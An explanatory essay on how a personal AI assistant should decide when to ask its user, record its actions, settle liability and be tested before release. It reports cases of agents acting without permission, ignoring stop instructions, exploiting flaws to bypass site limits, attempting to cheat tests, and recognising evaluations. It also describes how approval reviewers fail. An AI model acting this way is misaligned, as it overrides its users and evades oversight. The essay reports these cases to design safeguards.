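Ana may not see the question until her meeting ends, and by then the clinic may have given the slot away. Researchers at the University of Southern California faced this problem in 2000 with Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of their group an assistant called Friday. The Fridays rescheduled meetings when someone was late, found presenters and ordered lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) explains that each Friday learned what to do and when to ask from its user's earlier choices.

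At first, a Friday that had asked a question waited indefinitely for the answer, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room without any news. The designers then let it act on its own after five minutes, which led to new failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from past examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user didn't answer in time.
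- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

A fixed time limit works well only if the agent decides about as well as the user would. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a sequence of steps called a *transfer-of-control strategy*. The agent can ask the user, decide for itself, or get more time by changing the arrangement, for example by postponing the meeting. To choose a sequence, it weighs how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the user will probably reply, and how much the delay harms everyone else. The table shows the calculated value of four strategies in two situations.

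| Strategy | Small meeting, user in the office | Large meeting, user away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | −2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ask, then decide if there is no answer | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Ask, postpone, then decide | 42.05 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative number shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. But the table still shows that postponing helps slightly with a small meeting and does harm with a large one, so no single strategy suits every meeting.

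The new version could postpone a meeting at most three times. Users could also add their own rules, and some barred their Fridays from moving meetings to lunchtime or from acting alone in certain situations. Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the Fridays usually made at least half of those changes on their own. The Fridays never repeated the four failures, and their remaining mistakes were mostly asking a few minutes too early. However, some users started arriving early for fear that their Friday would postpone the meeting. The designers tested the system on their own research group, so other users might have been less forgiving.

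Ana's assistant could use a similar sequence. If the clinic is holding the Thursday slot until 15:00 and Ana hasn't answered by 14:45, the assistant can ask the clinic to hold it until 18:00. If she still hasn't answered by then, the assistant should risk the less harmful mistake, booking the slot if cancellation is free and letting it go if the $75 is nonrefundable.

### How carefully people approve

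The best published data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users are mostly programmers, and approving a command differs from approving a booking, so the numbers may not apply exactly to personal errands.

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But Anthropic also describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention after seeing many requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because a plan contains more to disagree with.

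Many users also avoid the requests. Sixty-two percent had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

People change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study, which jc-aiwiki summarises, use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users step in when something looks unusual. That may work well for a programmer with the agent open on the screen, but Ana can't supervise her assistant this way because she won't be watching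 it while she is at work.

Anthropic also ran a controlled study to see whether users catch mistakes when asked for approval. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding task without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer, which Anthropic calls *auto mode*, blocked 89% of the same commands.

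The testers had less reason to be careful than Ana would, because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision. But its data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

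The rule for asking assumed that Ana would catch every mistake. If she catches only a share *q* of them, the assistant should ask when

q · m · L > c

If Ana catches mistakes at the testers' rate of 13.6%, asking her about a 5% risk of losing $90 saves her about $0.61 on average, which is less than the $2 cost of interrupting her. She would have to catch at least 44% of mistakes for the question to be worth asking. A designer can therefore achieve more by making a few questions easy to check than by adding new ones.

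### Agents that didn't stop

Approval is useful only if the agent waits for it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent still deleted more than 200 emails. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it didn't stop, and she had to run to the computer it was on.

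Goldman (2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and that Yue called trusting it with her real one a "rookie mistake". Her real inbox was much larger. According to the website Accuracy, Yue said its size triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens a long conversation to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later admitted breaking the rule and promised it wouldn't happen again.

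Such a promise gives little protection, because the next compaction could remove it too. If the software had required a separate approval for every deletion, the model couldn't have deleted anything on its own, even after the instruction was lost. The case also shows why Ana needs a stop button that works from her phone and doesn't depend on the agent reading her message.

Some agents work around an obstacle when they should stop and ask the user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It describes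 most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

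The false tip seems to have a different cause from the workarounds. The model had permission to carry out tasks, and apparently nothing required it to check with anyone before submitting a form to real people. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing Claude's training. A personal assistant needs web access, so its designer has to decide which actions it may take there without asking the user.

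Ana's assistant could easily meet a similar obstacle. For example, the clinic's form might require a referral number that she hasn't provided. A good assistant would tell her the number is missing and ask whether she has it, rather than search her email for one or make one up, as a persistent agent might.

### What the user should approve

Designers can ask for approval at different points in an errand:

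| What Ana approves | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | She can stop any action before it happens | Twenty steps would cost her $40 worth of attention, and she would probably stop reading |
| The plan | She can correct a misunderstanding before the work begins | The assistant doesn't yet know what the clinics will offer |
| The final summary | She sees the actual time and price | The assistant may already have shared her medical details |
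| Only steps above a risk threshold | She gets few interruptions | Something has to recognise the risky steps |

Anthropic's auto mode is an example of the threshold design. Fixed rules allow some safe actions immediately, and a second model reviews the rest. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the user has to decide.

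In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. When it missed a case, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having already agreed. A reviewer for Ana's assistant might similarly treat her approval of one session as consent to a course of six.

Combining the designs seems best for Ana. She could approve the plan once, with limits in code enforcing her conditions, and then approve the final booking. Between those approvals, the assistant could look up slots and ask for prices without interrupting her, unless it needed to share something new or go beyond the plan. She would usually have to answer two or three questions. Participants in Project Deal had no final approval at all, which is easier to accept for a $20 trade between colleagues than for medical treatment.

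Zhou and Zhang suggest other ways to reduce the number of requests. An agent can explore the options with limited access and ask for more access only when it knows what it needs. It can also group operations that carry out the same decision, so Ana wouldn't have to approve the booking and the calendar entry separately. An earlier approval can cover a new step only while the conditions of that approval still hold.

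### A good approval screen

A request such as "Allow appointments.create?" would tell Ana almost nothing. The screen for her booking could look like this:

```
Book this appointment?

Example Clinic: knee physiotherapy, 45 minutes
Thursday, December 10, 17:00
$75, payable at the visit
$40 fee if you cancel after Wednesday, 17:00

The clinic will receive: your name, phone number, "knee"

The clinic is holding this slot until 18:00.
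If you don't answer, the assistant will let it go.

[Book]   [Change]   [Don't book]
```

Ordinary code should fill in the clinic, time and price from the clinic's signed offer, so that a misunderstanding by the model can't appear on the screen. The screen includes the cancellation fee so she can see how much a mistake would cost, and lists the details to be shared so she can catch a disclosure before it happens.

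The screen should highlight anything that differs from her request. If the only free slot were at 15:45, it should show "earlier than you asked for" beside the time, because someone who has approved ten similar screens could easily overlook the number. When the assistant requests more access, Zhou and Zhang recommend that it explain what the access would allow and whether a less intrusive option exists. For example, the clinic might accept a phone call from Ana in place of her referral letter.

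The "Change" button lets Ana correct a detail without starting again, much as LookOut let its users edit a draft appointment. The assistant should also save exactly what the screen showed and what she chose, because the record may help determine who pays if the booking is wrong.

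## Keeping records and settling who is responsible

Suppose Ana lets her assistant finish the booking while she is at work, and it pays $90 for a nonrefundable session on a day when she can't go. To decide who should lose the money, someone has to find out what she asked for, what the two agents agreed to and who made the mistake.

### What to record

A useful record lets someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the booking. For Ana's, that takes seven kinds of entry:

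| Entry | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ana's message, in her own words | Whether the assistant did what she asked |
| Authority in force | Her mandate, with its limits and expiry time | Whether the assistant had permission at that moment |
| What the assistant saw | The clinic's offer and the free times in her calendar | Whether someone misled it |
| What the assistant sent | Its acceptance, with the date, time and price | What the clinic could rely on |
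| Approval | The screen she saw and the button she pressed | Whether she agreed to these terms |
| Result | The appointment in the clinic's system and the charge to her card | Whether the agreed booking went through |
| Counterpart's receipt | The clinic's signed confirmation | Whether the clinic accepted the same terms |

The entry on authority has to show the rules as they were when the agent acted, because Ana may have changed her limits since. Blackburn and colleagues number each version of the rules, so a later reviewer can tell which version produced a decision. They also never edit a finished record. If someone disputes or reverses a payment, the system adds a new record that refers to the original.

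The model's own explanation of why it chose a day is much weaker evidence than the text it received and the tool calls it made. In the AgentTell experiment, agents sometimes disclosed information and then told users that they had not.

### Detecting later changes

A signature on each entry shows who made it and exposes any edit by someone without the signing key. It doesn't show whether someone has deleted an entry, or whether the signer has replaced one. Chaining the entries with a hash function H helps with both:

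hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Each hash depends on its own entry and on the hash before it. If someone changes the date in the fourth of seven entries, h₄, h₅, h₆ and h₇ all change. Deleting the fourth entry also changes every later hash.

The company that keeps the log could still alter an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. To guard against this, the assistant can send the latest hash to Ana's phone and to the clinic, which includes it in the signed receipt. An altered log would no longer match their copies of the hash. But chaining can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or an event that the assistant never logged. The best check for those is to compare the assistant's log with the clinic's.

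### Private information in the log

A full log of Ana's booking could contain her referral letter, her calendar and her $90 limit. Anyone who stole it would get all three. In a dispute, the clinic might also ask to see the log and learn the most she was willing to pay.

The assistant can reduce this risk by keeping sensitive text in encrypted storage and putting only a hash of it in the chain:

H(r ‖ text)

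Here *r* is a random number stored with the text. Without it, someone could find a short secret such as "$90" by hashing every likely price until one matched. To prove what one message contained, Ana reveals that message and its *r*, and anyone can check them against the chain. She can also delete a message without breaking the chain, though she then loses it as evidence.

An assistant can use dispute deadlines to decide how long to keep records. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), from a company that helps merchants contest reversed card payments, reports that Visa requires order confirmations from agents to remain available for at least 120 days. US credit card customers have 60 days from the first statement showing an error to report it. The assistant could therefore delete its copy of the referral letter soon after the visit but keep the offer, approval and receipt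 for at least four months.

### When an agreement binds the user

If Ana had sent a human helper, Sam, to book the session, a court would consider two kinds of authority. *Actual authority* covers what Sam reasonably believes Ana wants, based on her words and conduct. *Apparent authority* covers what the clinic reasonably believes Sam may do for Ana, again based on her words and conduct. Suppose she tells Sam to pay at most $90 but tells the clinic only that Sam handles her bookings. Sam has no actual authority to accept $110, but the clinic could probably hold Ana to that price because she gave it no reason to doubt Sam. She could then claim the extra $20 from Sam.

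Software can't take Sam's place in this arrangement, because a legal agent has to agree to act for someone else and a program can't consent. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* describes the legal status of AI agents as a key question in the UK, because they have no legal personality. Laws on automated contracts mostly avoid the problem by treating software as a tool of the person who uses it.

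In the United States, the main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, which the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions* reproduces as enacted there, has three rules:

- Two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did.
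- An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract, for example when the person clicks a button knowing that this will complete a purchase.
- Other law determines the terms of the contract.

According to the Act's official comment, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machine. Ana therefore can't escape a booking just by saying she never saw it. The Act does let people undo some of their own errors, such as typing the wrong quantity, when they deal with someone else's software and it gives them no chance to correct the entry. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This rule covers only human errors, so if Ana's assistant makes the mistake, she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps her only if the clinic had reason to notice.

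The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. The model law is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because nobody reviewed the system's actions. Under article 7, the parties can agree on who an automated message is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under article 10, using an automated system doesn't excuse anyone for breaking the law.

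Under Article 8, which is optional, the clinic couldn't rely on an action by Ana's assistant if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and the clinic knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Apparent authority has a similar limit, since the clinic couldn't hold Ana to Sam's promise if it knew that Sam had no permission to make it.

The credential may therefore determine what the clinic knew. If the clinic can read "appointment date no later than December 17" in the assistant's token, it has little excuse for accepting a booking on December 18. It can't read Ana's secret $90 limit, so it could reasonably accept $110 if the rule checker failed. Keeping the limit secret helps her bargain but weakens her case if the assistant exceeds it.

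### A session on the wrong day

Suppose Ana wanted Thursday, December 10, but the booking is for Thursday, December 17, when she will be away. Both dates are within her ten days, so the rule checker allowed the booking. The table shows the likely result in most American states.

| Source of the mistake | What happened | Who probably loses the $90 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's instruction | She asked for any day within the ten and forgot her trip | Ana | Her original message |
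| The model | She wrote "not the 17th", but the assistant accepted the 17th | Ana, unless her provider compensates her | Her message and the assistant's acceptance |
| The clinic's agent | The agents agreed on the 10th, but the clinic's agent recorded the 17th | The clinic | The offer for the 10th, signed by the clinic |
| A forged message | A stranger accepted the 17th in Ana's name | Usually not Ana | The clinic's copy of the acceptance, without a valid signature from her assistant |

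If Ana's calendar showed the trip, the assistant would be partly responsible for the first mistake, because a careful representative would have checked. The calendar entries the assistant read, with their times, would show whether the trip was listed.

The model's mistake is the hardest case for Ana, because the clinic did nothing wrong. It received a genuine acceptance and kept the slot for her. Her position would be stronger if her assistant had already told the clinic's agent that the 17th was impossible, because the clinic would then have had reason to notice the error. Otherwise she would have to claim against her provider. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law, and Greenwood found that none of four leading AI companies accepted a duty of care in its consumer terms. The provider would also hold the log that proves its product's mistake, so Ana should have a copy.

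If the clinic's agent made the mistake, the clinic can't blame the software. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, says businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Ana can prove her case easily if the clinic signed its offer, but without a signature she has only her assistant's log to set against the clinic's.

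Whether a forgery binds Ana depends on whom the forger deceived. If the forger sent the clinic a fake acceptance, it wasn't Ana's act and shouldn't bind her. But if the forger sent the assistant a fake email from her doctor recommending the 17th, the assistant's acceptance would be genuine, and the clinic could rely on it. Ana would be in much the same position as if the model had made the mistake on its own. The log could show that the email came from the wrong address, which would support a claim that the provider should have checked it. A thief who used the assistant's real key would be harder to expose, because the signature would be valid.

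Sometimes neither agent is clearly at fault. Reid and colleagues warn that agents' interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If Ana's assistant writes "next Thursday" to mean the 10th and the clinic's agent reads it as the 17th, each log will look correct. A court might decide that there was no contract, because the two sides never agreed on a day. Requiring a full date in every offer would prevent this dispute.

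### What regulators and payment networks have said

According to Chargeflow, as of November 2026 no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the UK was written specifically for purchases by AI agents. Ana's chance of recovering the money through her bank may therefore depend on which card her assistant used.

Regulation E covers US debit payments. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reads it as presuming that a payment is authorised if the customer gave an agent the credentials, even if the agent does something the customer didn't intend. The regulation's official interpretation already applies this to a relative who borrows a card and spends too much. The customer is liable until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use the card. Regulators haven't said whether software counts as a person under this rule. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg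 E Liability* (2026) warns that banks might end up covering agents' mistakes, because the regulation also requires them to correct "errors", including incorrect transfers. Ana's payment would be hard to call incorrect, since the right clinic received the right amount.

Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The rules also give customers a limited right to dispute a purchase, which could help Ana if the clinic recorded the wrong day.

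Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 are much clearer, and less favourable to users. According to Chargeflow, they make the cardholder responsible for any action by a company that provides payment agents. The company must get the cardholder's consent before it acts on payment instructions, and the instructions must have an expiry date. The rules add no separate dispute procedure. Mastercard requires clear evidence of what the user intended, but doesn't state who is liable in its published principles.

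US officials have mostly relied on existing law. Chargeflow reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was too early for new laws on AI agents. Ferguson also warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame and said that audit trails show what actually happened. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Perplexity treated a shopping agent as the user's tool, but it concerned access to a website, not who pays for a wrong purchase.

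In July 2026, the UK Treasury consulted on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, in *Modernising Payment Services Regulation*. It hadn't published its response by mid-November. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the central difficulty as an authorised agent that produces an unauthorised outcome. British payment companies usually bear the loss from unauthorised payments, so who bears it here depends largely on whether Ana's general permission counts as consent to this booking.

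The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would be the first EU law with rules written for such agents. Chargeflow reports that users could choose whether the agent must ask before every contract, before some contracts or never. If the provider had a conflict of interest or received payment for suggesting a contract, it would have to say so and get the user's confirmation, whatever the user had chosen. Users would not waive their consumer rights by using an agent. National law would still determine whether a contract was valid, so the proposal would not settle every case like Ana's. The European Parliament and member governments still have to agree on it.

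### Who should bear the loss

The argument for making users pay is that they choose the assistant, set its limits and benefit from its work. A clinic that accepts a genuine booking can't see what Ana told her assistant, and it may have turned away another patient. If clinics had to give refunds for every mistake by a customer's agent, many would probably block agents or charge more. Users who had changed their minds could also blame the software.

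But users can do little about a model that doesn't follow a clear instruction. The provider can test the model, improve it and spread the cost of its mistakes. If an assistant booked the wrong day for one in 1,000 sessions, and each session cost $90, refunds would cost the provider an average of 9 cents per booking. The CMA lists "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions" among the safeguards for a shopping agent, though only in an illustrative case study.

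Others would preserve the user's rights against the bank. The Center for Data Innovation wants the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to update Regulation E, because customers could otherwise lose their right to dispute a payment when an agent orders the wrong item. Banks are easy for customers to reach and already handle disputes, but they can't see the user's instruction or correct the model. A bank that refunded Ana would need a way to recover the money from whoever made the mistake. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the think tank CERRE, warns that without clear rules, users have little reason to trust agents and providers have little reason to offer them.

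It seems fairest for each party to pay for the mistakes it could have prevented. Ana would pay if she forgot her trip, the provider if its model ignored her instruction, and the clinic if its agent recorded the wrong date. A provider that couldn't produce the log should lose the dispute, since otherwise it would gain by keeping poor records. A $90 refund would also have to be automatic, because few people would go to court over that amount.

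## Testing an assistant before relying on it

A provider that has to pay for its assistant's mistakes has a good reason to find them before its users do. Ana also has a reason to find them early, because a refund wouldn't get her knee treated. She learns very little from one successful booking, since an assistant that fails one time in ten would usually pass that test.

### A test procedure

Ana can't run hundreds of practice bookings, so her provider or an independent tester would have to do most of this:

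1. List the assistant's duties, with behaviour that a tester can observe for each one.
2. Build cases with a known best outcome. The tester writes both calendars and sets both sides' price limits, so the best time and price are clear in advance. In some cases the right result is no booking, for example when the clinic's minimum is $95. A second person should work through each case to check the answer.
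3. Add dishonest counterparts. A simulated clinic can invent a competitor's price, keep asking for Ana's diagnosis or hide an instruction in a calendar invitation. Microsoft's *Running benchmarks* explains how to add attacks to SocialReasoning-Bench that target the user's privacy, the outcome or the agent's due diligence.
4. Repeat every case, because a model can respond differently to the same request.
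5. Inspect the steps as well as the result. An assistant might book the right session but send the clinic Ana's whole referral letter along the way.
6. Release the assistant with small powers, and widen them as evidence accumulates.

A few impossible tasks are worth including in the tests to see what the assistant does when it gets stuck. The UK's AI Security Institute once gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. A tester who checked only the result would have missed this behavior and seen an ordinary failure.

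### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a booking takes 20 steps, the assistant gets each one right 98% of the time, and any error ruins the booking. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole booking succeeds is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

To complete the booking 95% of the time, the assistant would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. If it checked its work and corrected half of its errors, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the booking 82% of the time.

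The same arithmetic applies to repeated bookings. An assistant that books correctly 90% of the time will get eight independent bookings right with probability

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

If Ana makes eight bookings a year, she should therefore expect at least one mistake in most years.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, turned this idea into a score called *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. The similar-looking *pass@k* requires only one success in *k* attempts. That makes sense for a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but Ana can't throw away a nonrefundable booking. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate is

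pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With nine successes in ten runs, 126 of the 210 possible groups of four contain no failure, so pass^4 is 60%. The tester then averages the results over all tasks.

Two assistants with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. An assistant with a 10% chance of failing at any task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The second is much easier to use safely, because the provider can block the kind of task it can't do.

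Rare failures take many runs to find. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, when no run fails, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

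This can also be used to decide when the assistant can book without asking. For Ana's nonrefundable session, the chance of a mistake has to be below about 2.2%, and it takes 134 runs without a failure to be 95% confident of that. The runs have to resemble real errands, so 300 copies of one easy booking wouldn't be enough. The calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker looks for the case that fails.

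### Where τ-bench and its successors stand

τ-bench tests an agent on customer service for an online shop or an airline. The agent has tools and a document with the company's rules, and another language model plays the customer, revealing details over several messages. At the end, software checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. In 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of solving the same shop task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, leading models now routinely exceed 80% on the first attempt in the older domains.

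τ-bench's successors are harder or cover more situations. In τ²-bench, the customer also has tools, so a phone company's agent might have to talk someone through changing a setting. τ³-bench, released in March 2026, added voice conversations and a banking test. Sierra reports that the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

The banking test, by Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), requires an agent to find the relevant rules among 698 documents while it talks to a customer. In March, GPT-5.2 scored highest, with a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6%. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.5, its pass^4 would have been only about 2%, so it must handle some tasks reliably and fail at others most of the time. Many models also did the right thing and then added something the customer hadn't asked for, such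 as a fraud dispute alongside a replacement card. Ana's assistant could book her session and then add a follow-up she hadn't asked for.

These scores are from before the release of GPT-6 Astra and other newer models, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the banking and phone-company tests as legacy evaluations. The firm's current index includes AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 tasks in business software, where an agent gets no credit for a task if it violates a guardrail. The same rule is sensible for testing a personal assistant, because completing a booking doesn't make up for leaking a diagnosis.

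Benchmarks can contain mistakes. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks leaves out 24 of the original 50 because of problems such as wrong answer keys or answers that broke the airline's rules. On the remaining 26, the two top-ranked agents had similar accuracy, 83.1% and 78.5%, but scored 0.77 and 0.50 for reaching the same outcome in repeated runs. Tests also lose their value if the agent has seen the answers. Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included test tasks.

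### Checking that the conversation supports the plan

A correct database doesn't prove that the agent behaved well. As systems-analysis.ru's *Τ-bench* explains, Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could make a change before the customer authorised it and still pass the test.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents HICO-Bench, a benchmark of 180 everyday situations, such as splitting a bill or arranging a meeting, in which two agents each have private information. After they talk, each separately records its version of the agreed plan. A program checks *feasibility*, meaning that the records match and satisfy both sides' private conditions. A language model then checks *integrity*, meaning that the conversation supports the recorded plan. An agent fails this check if, for example, it claims authority it doesn't have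 or records something different from what it promised.

Each situation comes in two versions that differ in one private fact, and no single plan is right for both. In Ana's case, for example, the clinic's agent could approve a $75 price itself in one version but would need the manager's permission in the other. An assistant that recorded a final deal in both would fail the version that required permission, even if the conversation was pleasant.

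The 13 models' rates of passing both checks ranged from 20.4% (Qwen3-8B) to 82.5% (Gemini 3.7 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 80.8%. Among conversations that an AI judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for achieving the agent's goal, 36% failed at least one check. A tester who relied on average ratings would have chosen GPT-5.6 Luna over Gemini 3.7 Flash because it scored slightly higher, even though it passed both checks only 52.1% of the time.

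The integrity check also catches agents that get the right answer by luck. In one example, the times two people disclosed for using a shared table didn't overlap. Qwen3-8B wrongly reported that they did, and its partner accepted this, yet both recorded a workable plan.

But the judge can be wrong too. A second model agreed with it on 90% of integrity decisions, and human experts agreed with it on 82% in a small pilot. For Ana's assistant, people should review a sample of conversations, including some that the judge passed.

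### What tests miss

Simulated users make mistakes that real ones might not. They can forget a preference, do a sum wrong or end the conversation too early, and the agent then gets a bad score for the simulated user's error. Simulated users can also be too uniform. According to *CAST* (2026), an extension called τ-trait gives them more varied personalities and adds a telehealth setting, which is closer to Ana's errand. A tester should still include some real people, who may answer six hours late or change their minds.

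HICO-Bench's main comparison uses Qwen3-8B as the partner for every model. This makes the scores easier to compare, but an assistant that does well with one partner may do badly with another. Some failures may come from the partner, since Qwen3-8B had the lowest score when it was the model under test. Ana's assistant should be tested with several different counterparts, including some that its developers haven't seen.

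Most tests also end after one errand, so they can't show whether hard bargaining would damage Ana's relationship with the clinic. A tester could run ten bookings in a row with the same simulated clinic and let both sides remember the earlier ones. This might also reveal whether the assistant keeps acting on an outdated preference.

The hardest problem is that a model may suspect it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release model tests. In 96% of episodes in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

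A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's analysis of the same model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Until someone measures this, a perfect test score deserves some doubt. Testers can make their cases more realistic by replaying real errands, with users' permission, and then compare the failure rate in testing with the rate in live use.

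### Releasing the assistant in stages

Because of such problems, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. It addresses much greater dangers than a wrongly booked appointment, but the same approach works for an assistant.

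At first, Ana's assistant could only suggest a session, and she would book it herself. Next, it could book sessions with free cancellation after she approved them. It could then book without asking at clinics she already knew, and finally book at new clinics and make nonrefundable payments. At eight bookings a year, Ana would need almost 40 years to observe 300, so the provider has to combine results from many users before it expands the assistant's powers. The provider should reduce those powers immediately after a serious failure and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

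Each incident should also become a new test case. After Summer Yue's mishap, for example, tests of email agents should include a very large inbox. Near misses make useful test cases too, such as a payment the rule checker stopped or a booking a user corrected on the approval screen.

Incident reports miss problems that users don't notice, such as a poor price within their limit, so the provider should also review a random sample of errands, with the users' permission and with their medical details removed.

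### An acceptance checklist for Ana's assistant

No standard sets these thresholds. They are reasonable starting points for a booking of about $75, and someone buying a car should use stricter ones.

| Check | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Books the right session, and the clinic's system shows it | No failures in 300 varied runs | The failure rate is then probably below 1%, so a $90 loss would cost her less than 90 cents per booking on average |
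| Stays within $90, ten days and weekdays after 16:00 | The rule checker blocks every forbidden booking, including values just over each limit | Ordinary code enforces these limits, so one failure means there is a bug |
| Protects her diagnosis, calendar and price limit | No improper disclosures in 1,000 runs, half of them with a clinic that keeps asking | She can't take back a disclosure, so the rate should be below about 0.3% |
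| Gets a good price | Average outcome of at least 0.5 when a deal is possible | This means $75 or less in her case, while counting completed bookings would hide bad prices |
| Ignores commissions | At most a 5-point difference in how often it recommends a clinic, over 1,000 runs with a commission and 1,000 without | Chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points |
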